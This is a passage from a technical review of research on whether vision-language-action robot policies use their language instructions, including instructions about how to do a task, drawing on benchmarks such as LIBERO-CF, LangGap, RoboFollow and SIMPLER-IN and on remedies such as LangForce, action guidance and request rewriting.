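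A separate experiment better isolates the effect of the commands. Gemini 3.0, with no special training, directed the policy through tasks with several steps. The robot completed 84% of the steps on average when Gemini could use most of the styles, and 64% when it could use only subtasks, as in SayCan. In one trial with only subtasks, Gemini told the robot to grasp a screw, but the robot picked up a piece of corn. Gemini had it drop the corn and repeated the command, but the robot took the corn again and then a mushroom. Gemini detected the error each time but had no command that would correct it.

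Pointing could help with a request such as "hold the banana by the stem". A vision-language model could find the stem in the image and send its coordinates to the policy, even if the policy had never encountered the word "stem". Chen and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its tasks, but not whether it used a requested grip. Their training commands also located each object by its centre, so the policy may have had little practice at gripping one end.

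The policy follows basic motion commands loosely. When told to "move left", it usually moves left and down towards something it can pick up, or towards a container if it is already holding something. This makes it easier to direct with few words, but it is a drawback for a user who cares about the path, because the policy may treat "go left" as a clue about which object to fetch.

The method also requires varied recordings. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to apply to LIBERO, where the demonstrations of each task are nearly identical. If the robot approaches the bowl from the same side in every demonstration, new descriptions can't teach it to approach from the other side.

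### Which wishes about manner fit the labels

π0.7 shows that a policy can learn several ways of doing a task and produce one of them on request, provided that the training data contains each way and labels it. But the researchers choose the settings. The robot always runs with quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that matches the fastest 15% or so of the recorded episodes. This amounts to one built-in preference for fast, tidy work, though it is easier to change than the one in BabyAI's reward, because changing it doesn't require more training.

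To make the robot take its time, a user would need to set a longer target episode length, but that might not produce careful movement. An episode can be long because the robot moved slowly or because it dropped things and had to start again, and Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes often contain fewer mistakes. Asking for 8,000 steps, quality 5 and no mistakes should rule out the fumbling, but only if the training data includes enough episodes that were both slow and good.

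The quality score records how labellers rated an episode on a single scale, so it can't express a preference between styles they rated equally. One user may like shirts folded in thirds and another in half. If both folds earned a 5, the robot will use whichever is more common in the data unless another part of the context specifies the fold.

The text and the subgoal images can convey more information than the scores can. An image could show a shirt folded in thirds or a gripper on the stem of a banana, but it shows a single moment, so it can't specify the route the arm takes or how hard it presses. The image model also works from the subtask and the labels, so an image can reflect the user's wish only if one of those already includes it.

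A language model could do that translation, much as GPT-4o mini turned "a bit more loosely" into a number for TacStyle. Given "the baby is asleep", it could set a longer target episode to slow the robot down, but π0.7 has no label for noise, and a slow robot can still bang a cupboard door. Speed was easy to label because a program can count the steps in a recording. To add a label for noise, someone would have to measure the noise in the recordings, or have people score it, and then retrain the model.

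## Do robot policies use the words they are given?

Some VLAs choose their movements almost entirely from the camera image. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one VLA in the usual way and a second copy that never received instructions, then tested both on 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. The ordinary VLA succeeded 47.8% of the time, and the copy without instructions 44.6%.

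### Scenes that give the task away

The copy did so well because the scenes revealed the tasks. People usually collect robot demonstrations by setting up a scene and repeating one task in it, so a cabinet in the image nearly always means "open the cabinet". Lian and colleagues describe the problem with conditional mutual information, which measures how strongly the sentence and the action are linked within a given scene:

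I(*ℓ*; *a* | *o*) = H(*ℓ* | *o*) − H(*ℓ* | *a*, *o*) ≤ H(*ℓ* | *o*)

H(*ℓ* | *o*) is the uncertainty about the sentence that remains after seeing the scene. If a scene goes with ten equally likely instructions, the uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits. If it goes with only one, the uncertainty is zero, and the sentence adds no information about the action. Data with one instruction per scene leaves out the scenes where a preference matters, which are those with several acceptable results.

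In three of LIBERO's four main parts, each arrangement of objects goes with one task, while in LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene. Lian and colleagues repeated their comparison on all four parts. In a related test, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave a blank instruction to three VLAs trained with normal ones. The table shows success rates.

| Part of LIBERO | Trained with instructions | Trained without | OpenVLA-OFT, blank | π0, blank | π0.5, blank |
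|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |

Without an instruction, a policy in LIBERO-Goal can do little better than guess which of ten tasks to perform, and most of the scores there are close to 10%. The last three columns are harder to interpret because a blank instruction was probably an unfamiliar input for these policies. π0's low scores may mean that it relies on the instruction, or only that the blank disrupts it. The copy trained without instructions avoids this problem, so it gives a better estimate of how much the image reveals about the task.

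### New goals in familiar scenes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO tests policies on their training tasks, with barely visible changes in where the objects start. When they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements and picked up the dressing. It also reached for the usual spot after they removed the bottle.

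This demonstration is weaker evidence than it seems, since each grocery scene has only one task and the robot didn't need the sentence. The researchers' tests with a changed task are more informative. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all scored above 90% on standard LIBERO but nearly always failed when asked for a different object or action. At least some of these tasks are feasible. In *World Action Agent* (2026), the general-purpose model Gemini 3.7 Flash, working from a written library of skills, completed a stove task from LIBERO-PRO in all ten trials.

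*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and wording. LIBERO-PRO's rewordings are mostly small, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the mug", while LIBERO-Plus may replace "plate" with "the flat surface used for holding food" (*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, 2026). The LIBERO-Plus rewordings lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change. The drop ranged from 14.0 points for one version of OpenVLA-OFT to 49.7 for the original OpenVLA.

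A small drop could mean that a policy understands many phrasings, or that it ignores them all. To find out which, Fei and colleagues changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. (They also report that a blank instruction seriously harmed OpenVLA-OFT only on LIBERO's long tasks, which conflicts with the 10.0% in the table for LIBERO-Goal. With ten tasks in one scene, the 10.0% is easier to believe.)

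Later policies score much higher on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on the benchmark's reworded instructions, but this score alone doesn't show that a policy uses the words.

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a proper counterfactual test with 50 tasks that pair familiar LIBERO scenes with new, feasible instructions. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the request, and whether it completed the scene's original task instead.

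| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the request | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0.5 failed some requests partly because it reached for the object it had learned to pick up in that scene. In one group of 15 tasks, it completed 24.4% of the requests. When the researchers removed the learned object from each scene, it completed 54.4% of the same requests. So π0.5 had the skill to do many of the tasks it had failed.

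Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, tested which part of the instruction the policy missed. They wrote 59 new tasks, each starting from the same scene as an existing LIBERO task, and ran each 20 times. π0.5 succeeded 93.8% of the time on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, the policy succeeded 29.3% of the time. When only the destination changed, for instance from the plate to the stove, it failed all 260 trials.

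π0.5 may also respond to a spatial phrase but misread it. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes a scene with identical bowls in which "the back bowl" meant the one nearest the robot, but the policy took the one on the left. Misreadings of relative positions accounted for half of the instructions that π0.5 failed in that study. There is evidence of the opposite fault as well: *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that an instruction can override what the camera shows.

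Nearly all of these results come from policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, often on scenes with a single task, so they mainly show the effects of that kind of fine-tuning. π0.7, which trained with a much richer context, put dishes in the trash when asked, even though this went against the usual behavior in its training data. The LIBERO tests also vary only what the robot should do and where. Two other benchmarks, RoboFollow and SIMPLER-IN, cover instructions about how the robot should do a task.

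### The stove and the hot plate

In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), Watts and Cui found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in all 50 trials with the instruction "switch on the stove" but in only one of 50 with "switch on the hot plate". The difference shows that π0.5 does not ignore its instructions altogether, since a policy that did would do equally well with either wording.

"Hot plate" is the less common name, and it contains "plate", the name of another object often found in LIBERO scenes, which may have added to the problem. But familiar words could fail too. In another comparison, "fire up the stove" worked 100% of the time and LIBERO's own phrase, "turn on the stove", worked 6% of the time. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's success rate by 56 percentage points. In one case, writing "pepsi" without a capital letter raised the success rate by 44 points.

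Watts and Cui searched for such cases. They used a language model to propose phrases that differed by one edit, then ran π0.5 with each phrase in 50 arrangements of the scene. They kept comparisons where success rates differed by at least 18 points and the difference was statistically significant, except those where the less successful phrase could have referred to a second object. They did not correct for testing 426 pairs, so chance alone could produce about 21 significant results. A gap of 98 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the examples are still extreme cases rather than typical rewordings.

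Large swings appeared in 44% of the pairs from tasks in π0.5's LIBERO training and in 5% of the pairs from other LIBERO tasks. On those other tasks, π0.5 succeeded about half the time whether the wording was standard, natural or deliberately convoluted. Watts and Cui suggest that π0.5 uses language only where it has been trained to.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, also from October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 comparatively insensitive to replacing words with synonyms or more general words, such as "fruit" for "apple".

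Their method, activation patching, traces the influence of a sentence through the network. They ran the network with the original instruction and saved the numbers that each layer produced. They then ran it with an altered instruction and put the saved numbers back into one layer. If *E* is the error in the predicted movement, measured against the original demonstration, the effect of that layer is

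*E*(altered instruction, layer restored) − *E*(altered instruction).

A large effect means the layer carries information from the sentence that changes the movement. Measuring this effect exactly for every layer is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used a quicker estimate called attribution patching and checked it on selected layers. The estimate agreed closely with the exact measurement for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.946) but almost not at all for π0.5 (0.089), so the findings about π0.5 deserve less weight.

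Both models reacted strongly to a blank instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". They reacted little when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, although a robot that understood the instruction well should do something different when the object is missing.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Watts and Cui ran whole trials. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 single moments from recorded demonstrations and compared the predicted movement with the recorded one, without running a robot, even in simulation. Everything had gone right up to each of those moments. In a real trial, a slightly wrong movement changes the next camera image, and the errors can build up until the robot misses the knob.

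The scenes also differed. The recordings came from LIBERO-10, the "Long" row in the table above, where π0.5 succeeded 71.6% of the time with no instruction. Replacing a word with a synonym can't matter much when the robot usually succeeds without the instruction. Watts and Cui used all the parts of LIBERO, including LIBERO-Goal.

Wulff and Cangelosi also averaged over many ordinary substitutions, whereas Watts and Cui searched for the most harmful ones. A few rewordings are disastrous, but most do little harm. π0.5 still succeeded 93.6% of the time when Watts and Cui tried ordinary rephrasings of tasks from its training.

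*LIBERO-Para* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) helps connect the two results because it tests whole trials in LIBERO-Goal, where the words matter, with thousands of paraphrases that were not chosen for their effect on π0.5. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) lists its results for many policies. π0.5 fell from 97.6% with the standard instructions to 71.4% with paraphrases, and a smaller policy, VLA-Adapter, fell from 98.2% to 46.3%. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the policy with the best average on LIBERO-Plus came fourth on LIBERO-Para, so robustness to changes in the scene does not guarantee robustness to new wording.

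Yin and Zhang also measured single movements. They compared the movement that π0.5 predicted from a paraphrase with its predictions for all ten standard instructions, and the closest match was the right task 94.1% of the time. In whole trials, the same policy succeeded with 73.6% of the paraphrases. So rewording can seem to have little effect on a policy's single movements even when the policy fails about a quarter of its trials.

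Another of their experiments shows that π0.5 does use its instructions in LIBERO-Goal. When they gave a modified version of π0.5 the instruction for a different task, its success on the original task fell from 75.59% to 2.88%.

Researchers disagree about which stage of a policy fails when an instruction is paraphrased. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) reports that LIBERO-Para attributes most failures to the policy misidentifying the task, but itself describes policies that choose the right object after a rewording and then don't finish the task. Yin and Zhang found something similar in VLA-Adapter. When they replaced one internal signal during trials with paraphrases with the signal from the standard instruction, success rose from 60% to 96%. They conclude that the network retains information about the task, but that small differences in how it encodes this information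 disrupt the part that produces the movements.

### Training the network to depend on the sentence

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective. Their method, LangForce, adds a reward for

log [π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) / *p*(*a* | *o*)],

where *p*(*a* | *o*) is the probability of the action given the image alone. Suppose the scene contains an apple and a pear, and the image alone would send the arm to the pear 90% of the time. If the instruction asks for the pear and the probability stays at 90%, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the network gains nothing. If the instruction asks for the apple and raises the probability of reaching for it from 10% to 80%, the ratio is 8 and the logarithm is about 2.1. By Bayes' rule, the same quantity measures how much easier it is to guess the sentence after seeing the action, and LangForce estimates it that way.

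Lian and colleagues added 64 special tokens, which gather the information needed for a movement, to get both probabilities from one network. The tokens can draw only on the image when placed before the sentence, but on both the image and the sentence when placed after it. The robot uses only the second arrangement when it runs, so it is no slower than before.

On SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot tests, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. SimplerEnv measures success with the ordinary instruction for each scene, so part of the gain may have come from better handling of objects. LangForce also can't add information that the data lack, so if every training scene comes with only one sentence, the inequality above still limits the words' contribution to zero.

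Yin and Zhang instead changed the network, passing the instruction through a separate text model that they left unchanged during training. This kept the camera image from affecting how the instruction was processed. VLA-Adapter's score on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 70.9% without training on paraphrases. π0.5, which already handled paraphrases better, gained only two points. *CoBoVLA* (2026), another design that separates language from movement, reached 81.1%, the highest score in its comparison.

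A related idea is to train the policy to mark the region of the image where it should act. *AffordanceVLA* (2026) tested this on a real robot with a drawer, changing only the instruction and not the starting scene. Its policy succeeded 86.7% of the time when asked to pick, compared with 46.7% for π0, and 100% of the time when asked to close the drawer, compared with 40.0% for π0.

### Mixing two policies' movements

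Counterfactual action guidance, which Fang and colleagues propose, leaves the trained policy alone and adjusts its output. At each step, one policy predicts a movement from the image and the sentence, and another predicts one from the image alone. The robot then carries out

*a*<sub>CAG</sub> = *a*<sub>image</sub> + ω(*a*<sub>image+words</sub> − *a*<sub>image</sub>).

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy, and a larger ω exaggerates whatever the sentence changed. Suppose the image alone would move the gripper 2 cm to the left, towards the old target, and adding the sentence reduces this to 0.5 cm. With ω = 2, the gripper moves −2 + 2 × (−0.5 + 2) = 1, or 1 cm to the right. SIMA's guidance used the same formula with ω = 1 + λ, but applied it to scores for possible actions rather than to finished movements.

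The simplest version gives the policy a blank instruction to get the image-only movement. On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%. Using a separately trained image-only policy instead raised it to 21.7%. On a real robot, that version improved success by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

In simulation, guidance reduced the old behaviour more than it increased the requested behaviour. With the separate image-only policy, π0.5 completed the old task 24.7 percentage points less often but the new one only 8.5 points more often. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the new task rose from 0.4% to 2.1%. It had hardly responded to the new instructions before, so there was little for guidance to amplify.

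### More varied data

Since the problem starts with the data, the obvious remedy is to record several tasks in each scene. Hou and Zhao tried this by training π0.5 further on some of their new LangGap tasks and testing it on those same tasks.

| New tasks in training | Original LIBERO tasks in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 28% |
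| 5 | 40 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 | 0 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 | 40 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

Hou and Zhao attribute the 90% to memorisation, a reasonable explanation for a policy trained on a single task. With five new tasks, the policy had to tell the tasks apart and mostly failed to. Training only on 16 new tasks made it worse than before, apparently because it lost behaviours from the original tasks that had happened to suit some of the new ones.

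They call this a fundamental limitation of current VLAs, but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. They trained on a single graphics card and updated only a small set of added weights. Chen and colleagues trained VLAs on nearly 2 million varied commands, and those models followed new instructions far better, though with help from a second model.

Adding paraphrases to the training data is easier than recording new tasks, but policies can remain sensitive to wording. Watts and Cui tested a version of π0 whose training on rephrased instructions had raised its success on natural requests by about a fifth. It succeeded 69% of the time when told "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", but only 8% of the time when "purple" was left out.

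### Rewriting the request

Watts and Cui address the problem by translating the user's words into words that the policy handles well. They scored 5,453 phrasings of robot tasks, some by running the policy in simulation and others by a rough estimate from recorded demonstrations. They then had Claude condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". A language model rewrites each request once according to these rules before passing it to the policy.

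On 12 tasks not used to make the rules, π0's success rate was 16% to 27% higher in relative terms than with the user's own words. This was a gain of four to seven percentage points, since the rate with the user's words was only about 25%. Rewriting requests raised π0.5's success rate on familiar LIBERO tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on the few requests that used those words. On unfamiliar tasks, the rules made no difference.

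Rewriting an instruction works when the policy can already follow another phrase with the same meaning. There may be no such phrase for a grip such as "by the stem", and simplifying the request to "pick up the banana" would lose the preference.

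## Instructions about how to do a task: RoboFollow and SIMPLER-IN

For the instruction "put the carrot on the plate, and hold it by the green end", most robot tests check only whether the carrot reaches the plate. Two studies from autumn 2026 also check whether the robot follows the rest of the instruction. One trained policies on scenes that allow many tasks, including tasks that differ in an object's route and final orientation. The other gave policies advice about how to move, then tested them on tasks in which only the instruction specifies which side, end or half to use.

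### Scenes that allow many tasks

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built simulated scenes for a two-armed robot in which the camera image can't reveal the task. They describe this property with scene entropy, which is the uncertainty about the task that remains for someone who knows the starting scene. It is nearly the same as H(*ℓ* | *o*), the limit on how much a sentence can add to an image, except that all paraphrases of a task count as one. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula is

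H = Σ<sub>s</sub> (*K*<sub>s</sub> / *K*) log<sub>2</sub> *K*<sub>s</sub>

where *K*<sub>s</sub> is the number of tasks that share scene *s*, and *K* is the total number of tasks. RoboFollow has 75 training tasks in six groups, four with 16 tasks, one with 7 and one with 4. The four large groups contribute 64/75 × 4 = 3.41 bits, the group of 7 contributes 7/75 × 2.81 = 0.26, and the group of 4 contributes 4/75 × 2 = 0.11. The total is 3.78 bits, about the same uncertainty as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks.

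LIBERO's four main parts average 0.88 bits, less than the 1 bit in a choice between two equally likely tasks, and nearly all of that comes from LIBERO-Goal.

High scene entropy forces a policy to use the sentence, but not to understand it. Each RoboFollow task has 50 demonstrations, and objects that keep the same arrangement move by only a centimetre or two between them. A policy could therefore learn 16 sentences as codes for 16 movements and do perfectly well on the training tasks. To detect this, Guo and colleagues test each policy at four levels:

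- L0 uses the scenes and instructions from training.
- L1 keeps the instruction and changes the scene, usually by swapping objects.
- L2 keeps the scene and recombines familiar words into a new instruction.
- L3 changes both.

For example, one training instruction is to take the block to the right of the red ball. At L1, the red and green balls trade places, so the robot should take a different block. At L2, the balls are back in their original places and the instruction is to take the block to the left of the red cylinder, which is the same block as in training. Every movement the robot needs at any level also appears in the training data, so the robot is unlikely to fail because it lacks a physical skill.

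The researchers also score intent and execution separately. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, waypoint or branch of the instruction, and the execution score measures whether it then completes that step. A robot that reaches for the right block and drops it gets credit for intent but not for execution. A fifth of each score depends on stopping once the task is done. A third measure, the completion rate, is closer to an ordinary success rate.

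### Familiar movements, unfamiliar sentences

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on all 3,750 demonstrations. The table gives completion rates for two of them.

| Scene | π0: L0 / L1 / L2 / L3 | π0.5: L0 / L1 / L2 / L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 97.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.9% | 98.8% / 42.5% / 58.1% / 40.1% |
| Object properties | 95.6% / 66.3% / 21.9% / 18.8% | 100% / 68.8% / 20.6% / 16.7% |
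| Route and orientation | 95.0% / 58.0% / 0.2% / 15.3% | 81.3% / 53.8% / 0.0% / 12.5% |
| Order, negation and conditions | 81.9% / 20.0% / 32.8% / 17.5% | 79.6% / 33.3% / 30.0% / 20.8% |

These policies clearly used their instructions. In the spatial scene, π0.5 completed 98.8% of the L0 trials with the real instructions but only 6.3% with an empty instruction, which is the rate it would get by always doing the same one of the 16 tasks.

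But π0 seems to have learned to associate each sentence with a place on the table. When the researchers swapped objects in the spatial scene, its intent score fell from 98.2% to zero. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes the same behaviour on LIBERO. After the requested object had moved, five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where that object had been during training, even though another object was now there.

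The instructions in the route-and-orientation scene are the closest to stated preferences. The robot has to move a coloured slab while avoiding or passing over another, and put it down facing a particular way. Policies learned to do this well when the sentences were familiar (L0), and π0 completed 95.0% of those trials even though the image didn't show which of the 16 tasks the user wanted. A VLA can therefore learn to change how it does a task when the user asks.

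At L2, its completion rate was 0.2%, and none of the nine policies exceeded 2.0%. The new instructions were not hard. In one example, "avoid passing over the red slab" became "pass over the green slab", and "long side facing right" became "short side facing front". The scene allows only two routes, so both versions describe the same movement, which the robot had already practised.

The 0.2% completion rate in this scene depends on the final stage, where the robot puts the slab down in the right place and orientation, so it doesn't directly measure whether π0 took the right route. The intent score, which also covers the route, fell less, from 96.3% to 29.7%. Eight of the nine policies had L2 intent scores between 23.7% and 33.2%, perhaps because they usually picked up the right slab before going wrong.

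The fourth scene covers instructions with "first … then", "not" and "if … otherwise". People often state preferences in the last form, as in "a pear if there is one, otherwise an apple". At L1, the researchers changed the scene but kept the sentence the same, for example by emptying a bowl so that the robot should follow the "otherwise" part. π0.5's completion rate fell from 79.6% to 33.3%. The published figures combine order, negation and conditions, so it isn't clear whether negation was harder than the other two.

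### Remedies that didn't work

A policy can fail to follow new instructions even when it is built on a vision-language model that can answer questions about the scene. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about the object-properties scene, such as the colour of the leftmost bowl. The model inside the fine-tuned π0.5 answered only three correctly, so poor scene understanding may explain that policy's failures. Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer vision-language model, answered 19 correctly, but a policy built on it did no better at following new instructions. Its intent score was 67.9% at L0, 6.3% at L1 and 31.1% at L2. The policies also differ in the part that produces movements and in their earlier robot training, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two vision-language models.

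Continuing to train the policy on visual questions alongside the robot data didn't help, and neither did LangForce. Classifier-free guidance made things worse, even on familiar instructions. A guidance strength of 1.2 lowered π0.5's L0 intent score from 93.6% to 55.9%, and 1.5 lowered it to 43.6%. Guidance compares the policy's predictions with and without the instruction, so it needs the prediction without the instruction to be stable. In most LIBERO scenes it is, because the image suggests a single task. In a scene with 16 tasks, that prediction is a guess among 16 movements, so guidance mostly amplifies noise.

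More data of the same kind helped a little. Doubling the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 raised π0.5's L2 intent score from 33.5% to 37.8%. Training with five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0% but left L2 about the same. The experiments did not include training on many different layouts, which seems the most promising remedy. If the red ball were somewhere new in every demonstration, a policy could no longer learn "right of the red ball" as a fixed place.

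In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. All six successes came from requests for "the blue cube" and "the larger blue object", which probably referred to the same object. When asked for the red cube, the robot reached for the blue one at least once, so some of the six successes may reflect a tendency to reach for the blue cube regardless of the instruction.

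### Advice that works no better than its opposite

RoboFollow's instructions about manner are part of the task. Park and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, instead add them to a task that the policy can already do. They split the sentence into *ℓ*<sub>what</sub>, which names the object and what to do with it, and *ℓ*<sub>how</sub>, which covers anything else that might help. An accurate how-level instruction should satisfy

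I(*A*\*; *L*<sub>how</sub> | *O*, *L*<sub>what</sub>) > 0

where *A*\* is an action that accomplishes the task, and the capital letters stand for the action, instructions and observation as random variables. In words, someone who already has the image and the task can predict a successful action better after hearing the how-level instruction. A policy that uses this information should succeed more often with it than without it, or at least no less often.

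This condition suits advice better than preferences. Advice such as "Come in from the left, there's a glass on the right" helps a robot succeed, but a preference such as "Hold the banana by the stem" may not, so the quantity above can be zero for a pure preference. A policy might even succeed less often when it obeys a preference, as the game agent did when asked to fight at close range.

Park and colleagues first tested advice. They ran five VLAs on four short tasks in SIMPLER (also known as SimplerEnv), such as putting a carrot on a plate, and collected the failures. For each failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the video and a timeline from the simulator, then wrote a correction of one or two sentences, for example to move the gripper further right before closing it. Gemini also wrote a reversed version of each correction, with the opposite direction, timing and point of contact.

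The researchers then reran each failed trial from the same starting position. In one rerun, they gave no advice but changed the random seed, so the policy tried again with different starting noise. In the others, they kept the old seed and added either the correct or the reversed advice. The table shows how many failures became successes.

| Rerun | Three general VLAs (390 failures) | Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better (294 failures) |
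|---|---|---|
| New seed, no advice | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Correct advice | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Reversed advice | 11.8% | 3.4% |

All five models did best with no advice, and none showed a statistically significant difference in performance between correct and reversed advice. A policy that used the advice should have done best with the correct version and worst with the reversed one.

The new seed gave the retry an unfair advantage, so Park and colleagues repeated the test with the same new seed in all three reruns. Across the five models, 20.9% of failures recovered without advice, 10.8% with correct advice and 10.5% with reversed advice. With the old seed and a neutral sentence that only urged the robot to succeed, 19.7% recovered. Adding a sentence therefore did little harm in itself, but sentences about movement reduced recovery by about the same amount whether they were correct or reversed.

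Poor advice doesn't explain much of this, since 44 of the 50 corrections the researchers checked by hand identified the real cause of the failure. The robot received the advice at the start, perhaps long before the moment it applied to. This delay doesn't seem to explain the poor results either, because corrections did just as badly in the trials where the trouble began at the first step.

In a live version of the test, a smaller vision-language model monitored the robot and gave it instructions during the task, much as Hi Robot's high-level model does. When the model gave instructions only after detecting a problem, the success rate for the three general VLAs went from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it gave an instruction at every check, the rate fell to 56.5%. Some of the instructions may have been wrong. The policies also hadn't been trained on short commands like these, unlike Hi Robot's policy.

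### One sentence for a whole demonstration

Park and colleagues suspect the training data. In Bridge, the dataset these policies learned from, one sentence covers a whole demonstration, so nothing ties particular words to particular movements. The sentences also vary little between demonstrations. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) examined several widely used datasets and found mostly repetitive commands built on a few templates.

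To test this explanation, Park and colleagues changed the sentences but not the demonstrations. They used public annotations of the robot's subtasks and basic motions to divide each recording into segments, then had GPT-5.4-mini write a sentence for each segment. For a demonstration of moving a spoon from a basket to a tray, the first sentence tells the robot to move down over the spoon and close the gripper at grasping height. This produced 272,662 sentences for 43,771 demonstrations, about six each. They trained one version of each VLA with these sentences added and another, as a control, with only the original ones.

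They then ran a counterfactual test of manner by comparing the robot's path under the correct advice with its path under the reversed advice. When the advice was to move left, for example, the robot passed if its path was further left than under the reversed advice.

| Training | Followed the stated direction | Median shift in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original public models | 53.5% | 0.21 cm |
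| Further training, one sentence per demonstration | 52.7% | 0.15 cm |
| Further training, one sentence per segment | 84.4% | 1.74 cm |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the new sentences had a large effect, although the 84.4% includes some very small shifts. In 61.9% of the episodes, the robot moved more than a centimetre in every direction the advice mentioned. The test covered only left, right, up and down.

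Success rates improved much less. Following directions more closely made the advice less harmful but not reliably useful. With segment sentences in training, the models recovered from 12.1% of failures when given correct advice, 9.6% when given reversed advice, and 14.4% when they simply retried. Only InternVLA-M1 recovered more often with correct advice than with a retry, and that difference could be due to chance. In the live test, constant instructions now lowered success by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 13.1 for the controls.

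Park and colleagues suggest that success in these tasks depends too little on the instructions, since a policy can often finish the tasks without them, and a second try often succeeds where the first failed. The training may also have been too light, since the researchers updated the language models only through a small set of added weights. The retrained policies averaged 52.8% on the original tasks, compared with about 67% for the public ones.

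Other researchers have found that detailed descriptions raise success. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to describe each segment of existing demonstrations in four ways: the motion, the layout of the scene, the pose of the arm and the purpose of the step. No single kind of description was best for every task. A small model that learned to write a suitable description for each task raised success on simulated kitchen tasks by five percentage points. The descriptions were meant to help the robot finish its task, and the measured gain was in task success, not in how closely the robot followed instructions.

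### SIMPLER-IN: the side, the end and the half

To measure obedience separately from success, Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN. Each of its three tasks has a condition that appears only in the sentence:

- In the path task, a barrier closes off one side of a carrot, and the sentence tells the robot to approach from the open side and leave the same way. The barrier blocks the robot but doesn't appear in the camera image.
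- In the grasp task, the robot has to pick up a long carrot by its green end or its orange end.
- In the place task, it has to put a spoon on the near half or the far half of a towel.

A scripted controller can solve all three. Each of the five VLAs got 24 trials per task, so each cell in the table below covers 120 trials. The first number in each cell is how many trials ended with the carrot on the plate or the spoon on the towel. The second is how many of those also obeyed the how-level instruction.

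| Training | Path: succeeded / obeyed | Grasp: succeeded / obeyed | Place: succeeded / obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original public models | 17 / 0 | 66 / 36 | 61 / 32 |
| One sentence per demonstration | 10 / 0 | 60 / 28 | 28 / 13 |
| One sentence per segment | 25 / 0 | 51 / 18 | 45 / 20 |

In the grasp and place tasks, a model would follow the instruction by chance about 50% of the time. The public models followed it in 54.5% and 52.5% of their successful trials. The models with segment sentences did no better, at 35.3% and 44.4%.

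The zeros in the path task are probably no worse than chance. The barrier has two panels. One closes the near or far side of the carrot, and the other always stands between the carrot and the plate. Both are only 6 cm tall, so a robot can lift the carrot straight over them and finish the task. The direct route to the plate crosses the second panel whichever side is open, so a robot that ignored the instruction would score about 0%, not 50%. The result shows that no policy gave up its usual route, but not that the policies confused the near side with the far side.

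An invisible obstacle is also an odd test of everyday behaviour, because real glass usually has visible edges or reflections, and a robot that bumps into an object it can't see can't use its camera to work out why. The task makes more sense as a test of whether a policy will take a detour only because the user asked for one, as some preferences require.

The grasp and place results are harder to excuse, since the policy can see both ends of the carrot and both halves of the towel. The wording of the training sentences is probably the reason. Of the 272,662 segment sentences, 83.5% mention a direction of motion, but only 0.24% mention the near or far part of something, and only about 11 (0.004%) identify part of an object by its colour. The policies learned the how-level words in their training sentences but did not learn to follow how-level instructions in general.

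All of these results come from one simulated robot arm doing short pick-and-place tasks. With 24 trials per model and task, the figures for individual models mean little, but the pooled results show no sign that the models followed the instructions about how to do the task.

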